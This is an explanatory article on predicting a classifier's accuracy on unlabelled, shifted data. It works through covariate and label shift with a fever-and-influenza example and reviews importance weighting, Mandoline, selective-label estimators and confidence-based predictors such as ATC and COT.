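# Predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled data: which distribution shifts the methods assume, and which models they have been tested on

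## Why accuracy cannot be predicted without an assumption about the shift

Out-of-distribution performance prediction means estimating a trained classifier's accuracy on new data that nobody has labelled with the correct answers. A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as an image or a patient record, to one of several classes. Developers usually measure its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. That measurement holds for later inputs only if they come from the same distribution as those examples, and often they don't. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a recommender system trained on American users and then offered in other countries, and an image model trained on photographs and then used on paintings.

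A model's accuracy on new data can be estimated by labelling some of the data and counting the mistakes. But labels are slow and expensive to collect, they have to be collected repeatedly where the data keep changing, and in medicine there may be nobody on site who can provide them. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model for magnetic resonance images deployed at a local hospital that uses different scanning protocols and may have no expert annotations. Performance prediction tries to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled inputs that accumulate once such a model is in use.

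### The task and its two outputs

The classifier, f, is not retrained or adapted to the new data, which distinguishes the task from domain adaptation. The source is the distribution on which the developers trained and validated f, and they have both inputs x and labels y from it. The target is the new distribution, from which they have only inputs. A performance predictor is any method that uses f and these data to estimate how well f performs on the target.

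Some predictors give an accuracy figure, say 81%, and their test is the gap between that figure and the true accuracy once labels turn up. Others give only a score that ought to be higher where accuracy is higher. A score can put several models in order on one target dataset, or several datasets in order for one model. The usual yardstick for it is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

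where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's place in the predicted order and its place in the true one. A ρ of 1 means that the two orders agree completely, and a ρ of −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten predictors and grades them all by rank correlation, because only a few methods estimate accuracy itself and developers generally have a pool of models to choose from. A ranking is enough for choosing among models. It is little help to a hospital that has one model and must decide whether to use it, because the rank correlation can be perfect even if no model in the pool is right more than 40% of the time.

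### How training works and how data can shift

Most of the classifiers in this literature are trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method. The developer picks, from the available functions f, the one with the lowest average loss on n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. For example, a spam filter can be fitted to make as few mistakes as possible on a folder of already sorted mail. ERM can do well when the source and target distributions are the same, but may fail badly when they differ.

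The symbols p_s and p_t denote probabilities in the source and the target. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and each of the two most popular assumptions is that one of the conditional factors is the same in the source and the target.

Covariate shift means that p_t(x) ≠ p_s(x) while p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x). Suppose a bank starts using its repayment model in a town with younger applicants. The mix of applicants changes, but an applicant with a given age, income and history is as likely to repay as before. The assumption is only useful if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, because the source data contain no information about p(y|x) for other inputs.

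Label shift means that p_t(y) ≠ p_s(y) but p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y). For example, when an influenza season ends, a smaller share of a clinic's patients have influenza, but influenza still causes the same symptoms.

Concept shift means that p(y|x) itself changes. For example, people who used to welcome a newsletter begin to mark it as spam, so the same message now has a different correct label. Some papers call this conditional shift. One of them, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), adds that if labels exist only for some cases, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted, the data can appear to show conditional shift when there is none.

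These categories overlap, because a change in class frequencies nearly always changes p(y|x) too. For example, a fever is weaker evidence of influenza in summer than in winter. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives exactly how p(y|x) changes once the new class frequencies are known, but there is no such rule for concept shift in general.

### One set of data, two accuracies

A small example shows why the choice of assumption matters. Let x be 1 if a patient has a fever and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the patient has influenza and 0 if not. The classifier predicts influenza whenever the patient has a fever. In the source, half of the patients have influenza. Of these, 90% have a fever, so P(x=1|y=1) = 0.9. Of the patients without influenza, 40% have a fever, so P(x=1|y=0) = 0.4. The classifier is right for 90% of the patients with influenza and 60% of those without, so its overall accuracy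 is 75%. The share of patients with a fever is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

The clinic then receives a large batch of new patients without diagnoses, and exactly half have a fever. How accurate is the classifier on this batch?

Under covariate shift, patients with a fever are as likely to have influenza in the new batch as in the source, and so are patients without one. In the source, 65% of patients had a fever and 45% had both a fever and influenza, so a patient with a fever had influenza with probability 0.45/0.65, or 69.2%. A patient without a fever was free of influenza with probability 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%. Half the patients in the new batch have a fever, so the model's accuracy on it is 0.5 × 69.2% + 0.5 × 85.7% = 77.5%.

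If we instead assume label shift, the fever rates within each class are unchanged, and the only unknown is the new share q of patients with influenza. To match the new overall fever rate, q must satisfy 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.2. The classifier is still right for 90% of influenza patients and 60% of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
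|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, influenza (correct) | 0.450 | 0.346 | 0.180 |
| Fever, no influenza (wrong) | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.320 |
| No fever, influenza (wrong) | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| No fever, no influenza (correct) | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.480 |
| Share with fever | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 77.5% | 66% |

Half the patients are feverish in both target columns, and that share is all anyone can observe, so the unlabelled data fit both assumptions equally well. But accuracy rises by 2.5 points under one assumption and falls by 9 under the other.

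Choosing the more accurate of two models also requires an assumption about the shift. Suppose a second classifier never reports influenza. It is right for 50% of source patients, well below the fever rule's accuracy. Under covariate shift, 58% of the new patients do not have influenza, so the fever rule is still more accurate, at 77.5% against 58%. Under label shift, 80% do not have influenza, and the second classifier is more accurate, at 80% against 66%.

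If neither assumption holds, p_t(y|x) can take any value, so when half of the patients have a fever, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A shift can also lower accuracy without changing the inputs. If the share of patients with a fever stays at 0.65 but every label is swapped, accuracy drops from 75% to 25% while the unlabelled data look the same.

### The general result

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves in general that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible p_t(y|x). This is true even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution p_s(x, y) and the target input distribution p_t(x), which is never available in practice.

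Anyone who knows p_t(x) and p_t(y|x) can compute the accuracy. For the converse, suppose that the available data are consistent with two different conditionals, p and p′, over two classes, 0 and 1. Consider a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever p gives class 1 a higher probability than p′ does, and class 1 wherever p gives it a lower one. At every input where the two conditionals disagree, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p than under p′, so its total error is higher under p. Since the available data are the same in both cases, no method can tell which error is the true one.

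Estimating accuracy is therefore in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target, even though accuracy is a single number, because both require p_t(y|x). The proof depends on the classifier f being arbitrary, so an assumption about f can replace an assumption about the shift. For instance, one can assume that f's stated probabilities remain correct on the target, but that is also a claim about target labels, and nobody can check it without having some.

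Garg and colleagues apply the result to the two popular assumptions. Both allow accuracy to be estimated by importance weighting, which weights each labelled source example by how common its kind is in the target relative to the source. The weight is p_t(x)/p_s(x) under covariate shift and p_t(y)/p_s(y) under label shift. In the fever example, the first formula gives feverish patients a weight of 0.77 and the others 1.43. The second gives influenza patients a weight of 0.4 and everyone else 1.6. The two calculations use the same labelled examples with different weights, so a method that converges on the correct accuracy under covariate shift must err under label shift, and vice versa.

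Their illustration uses two bell-shaped classes whose proportions change, and they state that the two formulas disagree for every classifier. This is slightly too strong. The last line of the derivation has a sign error. With the sign corrected, the gap between the two error estimates is the change in class proportions multiplied by the difference between the class overlap on one side of the decision boundary and the overlap on the other. The estimates coincide when the boundary divides the overlap evenly, for example when the source classes are balanced and the classifier is equally good at both. If 75% of influenza patients had a fever and 75% of the others had none, both assumptions would give 75% accuracy for the new batch, whatever the new class balance. Such symmetry is a special case, and the result still holds for classifiers in general.

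A predictor can still do well on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one in the same paper and report that it beats earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets. They accept that it must fail on some kinds of shift, since the theorem rules out a method that works for all of them. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that without an assumption about the shift, nobody can meaningfully predict the target labels or even their overall distribution. It attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to their intuitive appeal and computational convenience, neither of which is a reason to believe that a given dataset obeys them.

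### Why more unlabelled data does not help

A small target sample adds sampling error to any error from assuming the wrong kind of shift. If the clinic had seen only 1,000 new patients, the share of fevers would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That would give the label-shift estimate an uncertainty of about 1 point and the covariate-shift estimate about 0.3 points. With a million patients, both uncertainties would be negligible, but the 11.5-point gap between 77.5% and 66% would remain, because it comes from the choice between the two assumptions and the sample provides no evidence about which is right.

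Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for a related problem. A prediction set is a list of plausible labels that a classifier returns when it is unsure of a single one. They want the list to be short and to contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%, for each class separately. To do this they need a threshold for each class, and each threshold depends on how the classifier scores the target examples that truly belong to that class.

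The proof constructs two targets with identical inputs. In one region of the input space, both targets place examples of class c in the same way. In a second region, where the classifier scores class c poorly, only one target contains the class. A method without target labels receives the same data for both targets, so it behaves the same on both. If it lists class c often enough in the second region to be safe for the target that has the class there, its lists are needlessly long for the other target. The proof holds even with unlimited unlabelled data and for methods that use randomness. In a controlled test of the construction, all 180 pairs of label-free outputs were identical.

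Prediction sets differ from accuracy estimates, but both depend on how the target labels are distributed given the target inputs, which is unknown. More unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of p_t(x) but not of p_t(y|x). Han and colleagues note that the proposition concerns unrestricted shifts and does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or some other stated link between source and target.

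Han and colleagues also tested real shifts, setting a separate threshold for each class from source data alone, with a goal of 90% coverage. This helped when an action-recognition model was applied to new people, raising average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 73.5% to 81.0%. When the same kind of model was applied to recordings from another dataset with other sensors, overall coverage was about 50% with or without the separate thresholds. On a shift from sketches to photographs, coverage improved for the single worst class but fell for the weakest tenth as a whole, and the lists grew from about 5 labels to about 14. According to Han and colleagues, a user could not have predicted from the source thresholds which of these outcomes to expect.

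Unlabelled data can reveal that something has changed, such as the share of the clinic's patients with a fever falling from 65% to 50%. However, *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes shift types as "generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data". Its method therefore requires two unlabelled target samples with different class proportions. The information needed to identify the shift must come from additional data of this sort, labels, or knowledge of how the data arise.

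### What the field has left open

The survey by Yu and colleagues found that few published predictors come with a description of the shifts they suit. Most of the methods it reviews address covariate shift without stating it as a condition. The exception it names is *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022), which lets the labels and a few features change together. The survey's finding is a judgement from reading the literature, not a count, but *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives it some support, describing existing approaches as relying mainly on empirical heuristics drawn from the model's outputs. Such heuristics are also valid only under certain conditions, but their users have no list of them, and at the clinic would have no warning that a reported 77.5% might really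 be 66%.

The survey also observed that researchers had tested their predictors on many network architectures but only on models trained by ERM. Some other training methods are designed to keep accuracy high under distribution shift, and they can change both what a model relies on and how confident it is. A predictor that estimates accuracy from the confidence of ERM models may therefore not work on models trained this way. ODP-Bench, a later paper by Yu and colleagues that shares three authors with the survey, tested its ten predictors on models from four such training methods, but on only one image dataset.

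## Reweighting labelled data when only the inputs change

The derivation of importance weighting uses the covariate shift assumption in only one step, so it is easy to see what the method depends on.

### The weighted estimate

Let c(x, y) be 1 if the classifier predicts y for input x, and 0 if it predicts anything else. Target accuracy is the average of c over the target distribution:

A = Σ p_t(x) p_t(y|x) c(x, y).

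Under covariate shift, the source data can supply the unknown p_t(y|x), so

A = Σ p_t(x) p_s(y|x) c(x, y).

Multiplying and dividing by p_s(x) turns this into an average over the source, with a weight w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) on each input:

A = Σ w(x) p_s(x) p_s(y|x) c(x, y).

A sample of n labelled source examples then gives the estimate (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ, yᵢ).

If the clinic in the influenza example has 1,000 labelled patients, the classifier is right for 450 of the 650 with a fever and 300 of the 350 without. Each patient with a fever gets a weight of 0.5/0.65 = 0.769, and each patient without gets 0.5/0.35 = 1.429. The formula then gives (450 × 0.769 + 300 × 1.429)/1,000, the same 77.5% as before. Many implementations divide by the sum of the weights instead of n. This is called self-normalisation, and it keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. It doesn't change the result here because the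 weights sum to 1,000, which is also n.

### Estimating the weights

The weights can be computed by counting when the input is a single yes-or-no feature, but images and long patient records hardly ever repeat, so their weights have to be estimated with a model. One could model p_s(x) and p_t(x) separately and divide, but where p_s(x) is small, a slight error in it causes a large change in the ratio. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

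A simple way to estimate the weights is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) points out that any probabilistic classifier trained to do this also provides estimates of the weights. If it gives input x a probability g(x) of coming from the target, then w(x) = (n_s/n_t) × g(x)/(1 − g(x)), where n_s and n_t are the source and target sample sizes. Suppose the clinic pools its 1,000 source patients with 2,000 new ones. The pool contains 650 feverish source patients and 1,000 feverish new ones, so the odds that a feverish patient is new are 1,000/650. Halving these odds corrects for the target sample being twice as large and gives a weight of 0.769 again.

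The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a function r(x) to the ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x) without a classifier. It compares r(x)p_s(x) with the target distribution p_t(x) using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_t(x) log[p_t(x)/(r(x)p_s(x))], which is zero when the two agree. Only the part −Σ p_t(x) log r(x) depends on r, so KLIEP maximises the average of log r over the target sample. It also requires r to average 1 over the source sample, since otherwise r could grow without limit. In the version that *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) describes, r is a sum of fixed non-negative functions with non-negative coefficients. This makes the problem convex, so a standard optimiser can find the best solution.

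For the clinic, r has two values, a for patients with a fever and b for the rest. KLIEP maximises 0.5 log a + 0.5 log b subject to 0.65a + 0.35b = 1. The solution is a = 0.5/0.65 and b = 0.5/0.35, the same weights as before.

Both procedures use only the inputs, so they return the same weights whatever caused the inputs to change. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested how the cause affects weighting, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They measured the model's performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When they sampled more of the less active users, weighting estimated F1 with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then simulated a failed database join, which set the activity features to zero for a random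 half of the users. Many of these users were still active, so a zero no longer indicated the same risk of leaving. The error of weighting rose to 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

### Target inputs with no source counterpart

Even when p(y|x) is stable, weighting can fail if the labelled data include no examples of some kinds of target input. Suppose that a fifth of the clinic's new patients are children, that all the labelled patients were adults, and that the weighted accuracy for adults is 77.5%. The true accuracy could be from 62%, if the classifier is wrong for every child, to 82%, if it is right for every child. The plain formula gives 62%, because no labelled example represents the children. The self-normalised formula gives 77.5%, as if the classifier were as accurate for children as for adults.

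One sign of this problem is that a source-versus-target classifier gives some target inputs a probability close to 1 of coming from the target. Another is that the weights it produces average less than 1 over the source, here 0.8. KLIEP and self-normalisation hide this second sign because they force the average to 1.

Reweighting also gives a wrong estimate when the source and target don't overlap on a feature that has no effect on accuracy. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features. The second lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target, and is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. Weighting on both features gives every source example a weight of zero, so the estimated accuracy is also zero. Weighting on the first feature alone gives the correct estimate. A date field would cause the same problem if the labelled records were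 from last year and the unlabelled ones from this year.

### A few very large weights

More often, the source has a few counterparts to the target inputs. Suppose all target inputs have a feature that only 1% of source inputs have. Those source inputs get a weight of 100 and the others get 0, so with 1,000 labelled examples, the estimate depends on ten. If the accuracy is about 75%, the estimate's standard error is about 14 percentage points. Chen and colleagues simulated such a feature that was irrelevant to the task. When it was rare enough in the source, classifier-based weighting did worse than using the unweighted source accuracy.

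The usual check is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which approximates how many labelled target examples would give an equally precise estimate. It is 10 in the case just described. For the clinic's 1,000 patients it is 1,000²/(650 × 0.769² + 350 × 1.429²), or about 910, so weighting costs little precision there.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues falls in between. They took a model that classifies faces as male or female and raised the share of blurry images from 1% in the source to 30% in the target. A blurry source image then has a weight of 30 and a sharp one 0.707, so 10,000 labelled images have an effective sample size of about 1,050. This figure is too high because the derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats the size of the weights as unrelated to the quantity being averaged, whereas this model is right on only 91% of the heavily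 weighted blurry images and 97.5% of the sharp ones. Calculating the variance directly gives an effective sample size of about 550.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticise the formula for this reason and because its value can never fall below 1, so it cannot detect an estimator whose variance is infinite. Even when the source and target are both normal distributions, the weights have infinite variance if the target's standard deviation is 1.5 times the source's, yet a given sample may contain no extreme weight. The formula also doesn't detect missing counterparts, and would still give 910 with the children in the new batch. A high effective sample size is therefore weak evidence in favour of an estimate, though a low one is a good reason to distrust it.

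A common remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. Leest and colleagues use a cap of 5 in their main experiments. In the face example, capping the weights at 5 and then self-normalising them would give an estimate of 97.1%. The source accuracy is 97.4% and the true target accuracy is 95.6%, so the estimate would miss about four-fifths of the decline.

### Weighting on slices instead of features

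Chen and colleagues' method, Mandoline, avoids many extreme weights by ignoring most of the input. The user writes slicing functions, which are yes-or-no questions about an example, such as whether an image is blurry or whether a sentence contains the word "not". A version of KLIEP then compares how often each combination of answers occurs in the source and in the target. The method fits the weights on half of the labelled data and estimates accuracy on the other half. It can also correct for a slicing function's wrong answers if the user knows how often they occur.

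| Average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points | Blurry faces (ResNet-50) | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs | Sentence pairs, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unadjusted | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Classifier weights on all features | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Chen and colleagues created the first two shifts by changing the proportions of groups, and gave Mandoline those same groups as slices. In the harder sentence-pair test, eight models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the target dataset covered many more kinds of text than the source. Nobody knew the right slices, so Chen and colleagues built slices from each model's predictions and uncertainty. Mandoline still had the lowest average error, and its advantage was largest for the model whose accuracy was predicted worst.

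A missing slice introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose the user supplies the properties g but overlooks a relevant property h. The error bound for Mandoline then contains the term

Σ |p_t(h|g) − p_s(h|g)| p_t(g),

which measures how much h changes among examples that look alike on g. Even if p(y|x) is stable for complete inputs, p(y|g) is not, so what was covariate shift on the full input is concept shift on the slices.

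Another sentence-pair test shows how large this bias can be. The target was HANS, a dataset in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. In the main source dataset, the second sentence was labelled as not following from the first in only 1.7% of such pairs, against half in HANS. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the source so that it would contain some pairs like those in the target. With word overlap as the only slice, Mandoline's error was 16.9 points. It fell to 5.9 after they added slices for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and model uncertainty. A text classifier trained to separate source from target picked out the added HANS pairs perfectly. Weighting with this classifier alone gave an error of 1.2 points, so in this case it was more useful than the slices based on the user's knowledge of the data. Adding its output as another slice reduced Mandoline's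 error to 0.6.

### Simulating outcomes instead of weighting them

Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, also state the assumption explicitly but use no weights. They fit a parametric model of y given x to the labelled data and use it to simulate outcomes for both the labelled and the unlabelled inputs. Then they refit the predictor to the simulated training outcomes, measure its error on the simulated target outcomes, and average over many repetitions. No single example can dominate the estimate, but its accuracy depends on the parametric model being right, including in regions with few labels. The estimate also averages over models that could have come from the same training inputs, so it does not exactly describe one fixed classifier. In simulations with 100 training cases and 50 features, the estimate followed the true error as the target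 inputs spread out, while cross-validation became increasingly inaccurate.

### When the source labels are also selective

All of these methods need labelled source data that represent the source. Hospitals often have outcomes only for the patients whom a clinician chose to test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Annie Ulichney and Amanda Coston of the University of California, Berkeley, estimate a model's average loss on the target when labels are selective and the inputs also shift. They make four assumptions:

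- Among source patients with the same recorded features, whether a label exists is unrelated to the outcome.
- The source and the target differ only by covariate shift.
- Every kind of source patient has some minimum chance of having a label.
- The ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x) has an upper limit, so every kind of target patient also occurs in the source.

The first two assumptions cannot be tested directly from the data. If all four hold, a labelled source patient needs the weight w(x)/π(x), where π(x) is the probability that a source patient with inputs x has a label. If the clinic had tested only 30% of its patients without a fever, each of those tested would have a weight of 1.429/0.3, or about 4.8. Because the weight is the product of two corrections, w(x) and 1/π(x), it can be large even when neither is extreme.

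Ulichney and Coston reduce the dependence on these weights with double machine learning. They train a model μ(x) to predict the classifier's loss from a patient's features, average its predictions over the target patients, and use the labelled source patients to correct its mistakes:

(1/n_t) Σ_target μ(xⱼ) + (1/n_s) Σ_source Dᵢ [w(xᵢ)/π(xᵢ)] [Lᵢ − μ(xᵢ)].

Here Dᵢ is 1 if source patient i has a label and 0 otherwise, and Lᵢ is the observed loss. The method fits μ, w and π on different data from those used for the final average. The remaining bias depends on the error in μ multiplied by the errors in the weights, so two modest errors produce a much smaller bias. Under further conditions on how quickly these errors shrink, the method also gives valid confidence intervals.

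Ulichney and Coston tested it on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. The source was a hospital with fairly typical patients, and patients in the three targets differed in age or ethnicity. They used real patient features but simulated the outcomes and the choice of whom to label, so that they would know the true loss. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label.

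The paper plots the errors but does not tabulate them. Its estimator had the smallest bias at all three target hospitals. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the loss, and did so more as labelling depended more on patients' features. A method that corrected only for selective labels was nearly unbiased when the patient population did not change, but not at the other hospitals. Simply multiplying the two weights also left considerable bias. The estimator's advantage was less clear for root mean squared error, which includes random variation as well as bias. On that measure, the covariate-shift method did about as well as the paper's estimator at one hospital, and the selective-labels method did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

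Ulichney and Coston also applied the estimators to real laboratory results, such as markers of heart damage, which exist only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test. For a marker of cardiac stress at two hospitals, the selective-labels method estimated a much lower loss than their own method did. Because there are no results for the untested patients, the comparison cannot show which estimate was closer to the truth.

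They violated each assumption in separate simulations. Their estimator performed well when the source and target had limited overlap. But when p(y|x) changed, or when an unrecorded variable influenced both the outcome and the decision to test, every method's bias grew with the size of the violation.

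## Predictors that use the model's own outputs, and the assumption they leave unstated

Importance weighting requires an estimate of how the inputs have changed, which is hard to get for images and text. Many predictors avoid this step by using only the classifier's outputs on the target data. For each input, a classifier typically computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to 1, and the largest is the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

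### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest predictor, average confidence (AC), estimates accuracy as the classifier's mean confidence over the target inputs. The estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the target, meaning that it is right for 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers commonly apply temperature scaling first. They divide all logits by a number T, which they choose so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled source data. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing the class it predicts.

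Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the measured source accuracy and adds the change in average confidence:

DoC = source accuracy + (average target confidence − average source confidence).

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of source examples, and its average confidence is 90% on the source and 85% on the target. AC estimates target accuracy at 85%, and DoC estimates it at 75%. DoC accounts for overconfidence if it is equally large on both distributions.

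Now suppose the clinic's fever rule reports ideal probabilities. Its confidence is 0.692 for patients with a fever and 0.857 for the rest, which matches how often it was correct for each group in the source. Half of the new patients have a fever, so AC is 0.5 × 0.692 + 0.5 × 0.857 = 77.5%. DoC gives the same result because average confidence and accuracy were both 75% in the source.

This estimate is correct under covariate shift, but both methods also give it under label shift, when the true accuracy is 66%. Under label shift, only 36% of the new patients with fever have influenza, and 96% of those without fever do not have it, but the classifier's confidence is still 0.692 for the first group and 0.857 for the second.

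The reason is visible in the formula. If ŷ(x) is the predicted class, the ideal confidence is p_s(ŷ(x)|x), and its average over the target is

Σ p_t(x) p_s(ŷ(x)|x).

Importance weighting under covariate shift estimates the same quantity as average confidence (AC). Anyone who calibrates a model on source data and then trusts its average confidence on other data therefore assumes that p(y|x) has stayed the same, although AC's definition doesn't mention a shift.

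### Why covariate shift is still not enough

Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition than having the ideal probabilities in the clinic example. Suppose half of the source photographs show daytime scenes and the other half night scenes. A classifier gives every photograph a confidence of 0.8, but is right for 90% of the daytime ones and 70% of the night ones. It is calibrated on the source because it is right for 80% overall.

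If the target contains only night scenes, AC and DoC both predict 80% accuracy, which is 10 points too high, even though p(y|x) hasn't changed. Temperature scaling can't correct this because average confidence already equals accuracy on the source. Importance weighting would give the correct 70% if the weights distinguished day from night.

Let a(x) be the probability that the classifier is right on input x. Calibration on the source only means that, for example, a(x) averages 0.8 over the source inputs with confidence 0.8. A target with a different mix of inputs at that confidence can have a different average. Under covariate shift, AC is correct if the confidence equals a(x) for every input, or if the mix of inputs within each confidence level stays the same, but covariate shift doesn't guarantee either condition.

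The two groups could also be classes, such as dogs and cats, that a person can always tell apart in the photographs. A target with only cats would then satisfy both covariate shift and label shift, and AC could still be 10 points too high.

One baseline that Garg and colleagues test doesn't need the model to be calibrated. It reweights the labelled source errors as Mandoline does, using bins of similar confidence as the slices, so it measures the accuracy in each bin instead of relying on the model's confidence. But each bin's accuracy must still be the same on the target as on the source. In the photograph example, all the images share one bin, so the estimate is again 80%.

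### Average thresholded confidence

The predictor that Garg and colleagues propose, average thresholded confidence (ATC), counts confident predictions instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled source data that it was not trained on.
2. Give each of these examples a score. This is either the confidence or the negative entropy, Σ p_k log p_k, which uses the probabilities of all the classes.
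3. Set a threshold t so that the share of source examples scoring below t equals the error rate.
4. Report the share of target inputs scoring below t as the estimated target error.

For example, suppose a classifier gets two of ten source images wrong, and its confidences on the ten are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.56. A threshold of 0.7 matches the number of errors, because two of the confidences are below it. If four of ten target images have confidences below 0.7, ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%.

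The two images below the threshold may not be the two that the classifier got wrong. ATC only makes the number of correct predictions below the threshold equal the number of wrong ones above it. Its target estimate is right if these two numbers are also equal on the target data.

ATC's errors may not cancel, even when AC is exactly right. Suppose that each confidence equals a(x), that p(y|x) is fixed, and that source confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The source accuracy is then 75%, so ATC sets its threshold at 0.625, which leaves a quarter of the source examples below it. If target confidences are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, the true accuracy is 87.5%, but ATC predicts 100%. If they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.75, the true accuracy is 62.5%, but ATC predicts 50%.

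ATC exaggerates the change in accuracy in both cases. This may partly explain its good results in practice, because networks' average confidence often falls less than their accuracy on shifted data. ATC also needs confidence scores that vary enough to set its threshold. The clinic's classifier has only two confidence levels, and no threshold puts 25% of source patients below it. The closest available share is 0%, so ATC would predict 100% accuracy for every target.

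Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works for one kind of shift. In their example, the sign of one feature determines the label, and a second, spurious feature usually matches the label. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the two features and makes mistakes only where they indicate different labels.

For example, suppose the first feature is spread uniformly between −1 and 1 and the second contributes either −0.4 or 0.4. Where the features conflict, the classifier is wrong whenever the first is smaller in size than 0.4, which is 40% of these cases. Its confidence grows with the distance of the sum from zero, and ATC's threshold corresponds to a distance of 0.2. The conflicting cases below this threshold are those where the first feature's size is between 0.2 and 0.6, which is also 40% of them, and no other cases fall below it. If conflicting cases rise from 10% of the source to 50% of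 the target, the error rises from 4% to 20%, and ATC's estimate is also 20%.

The proof requires the examples within each group to keep the same distribution. If the first feature reaches a size of only 0.5 in the target, the classifier is wrong in 80% of conflicting cases, but ATC flags only 60%. If these cases make up half of the target, the true error is 40% but ATC estimates 30%. The first feature still determines the label, so this failure also occurs under covariate shift. In experiments, ATC's errors were largest when the target contained unfamiliar subtypes of a class, such as dog breeds missing from the training data.

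### Confidence optimal transport

AC ignores how the predictions are divided among the classes. If a classifier answers "cat" with 99% confidence for every image in a blurred dataset of ten equally common classes, including cats, AC predicts 99% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 10%.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, address this problem by adding a quota for each class. Their method, COT, assigns the target inputs to classes in the same proportions as the source labels. Assigning an input to class k costs 1 − p_k(x), where p_k(x) is the classifier's probability for that class. COT finds the assignment with the lowest total cost, and its average cost is the estimated error:

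COT error = min (1/n) Σ [1 − p_k(j)(xⱼ)],

where k(j) is the class assigned to input j. In the blurred-image example, only 10% of the images can be assigned to "cat". The other 90% cost almost 1 each, so the estimated accuracy is about 10%.

The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another by moving probability the shortest total distance. Lu and colleagues define the distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the assigned class and 0 elsewhere. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023), by Lu and a larger group, uses the largest single difference. Both definitions reduce to 1 − p_k(x) because the probabilities sum to 1.

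Without the quotas, COT would assign every input to its most probable class and give the same estimate as AC, so its estimated error is never lower than AC's. The pseudo-label shift is the smallest share of predictions that would have to change for the predicted class counts to match the true ones. The later paper also proves that COT's estimated error is at least half this share if class frequencies are the same in the source and target. Meeting the quotas means assigning at least this share of inputs to a class other than their most probable one. Any such class has a probability of at most 0.5, so each of these inputs adds an error of at least 0.5.

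The quotas make COT's estimate worse if class frequencies do change. If all the blurred images really were cats, the classifier would be right every time, but COT would still estimate its accuracy at about 10%.

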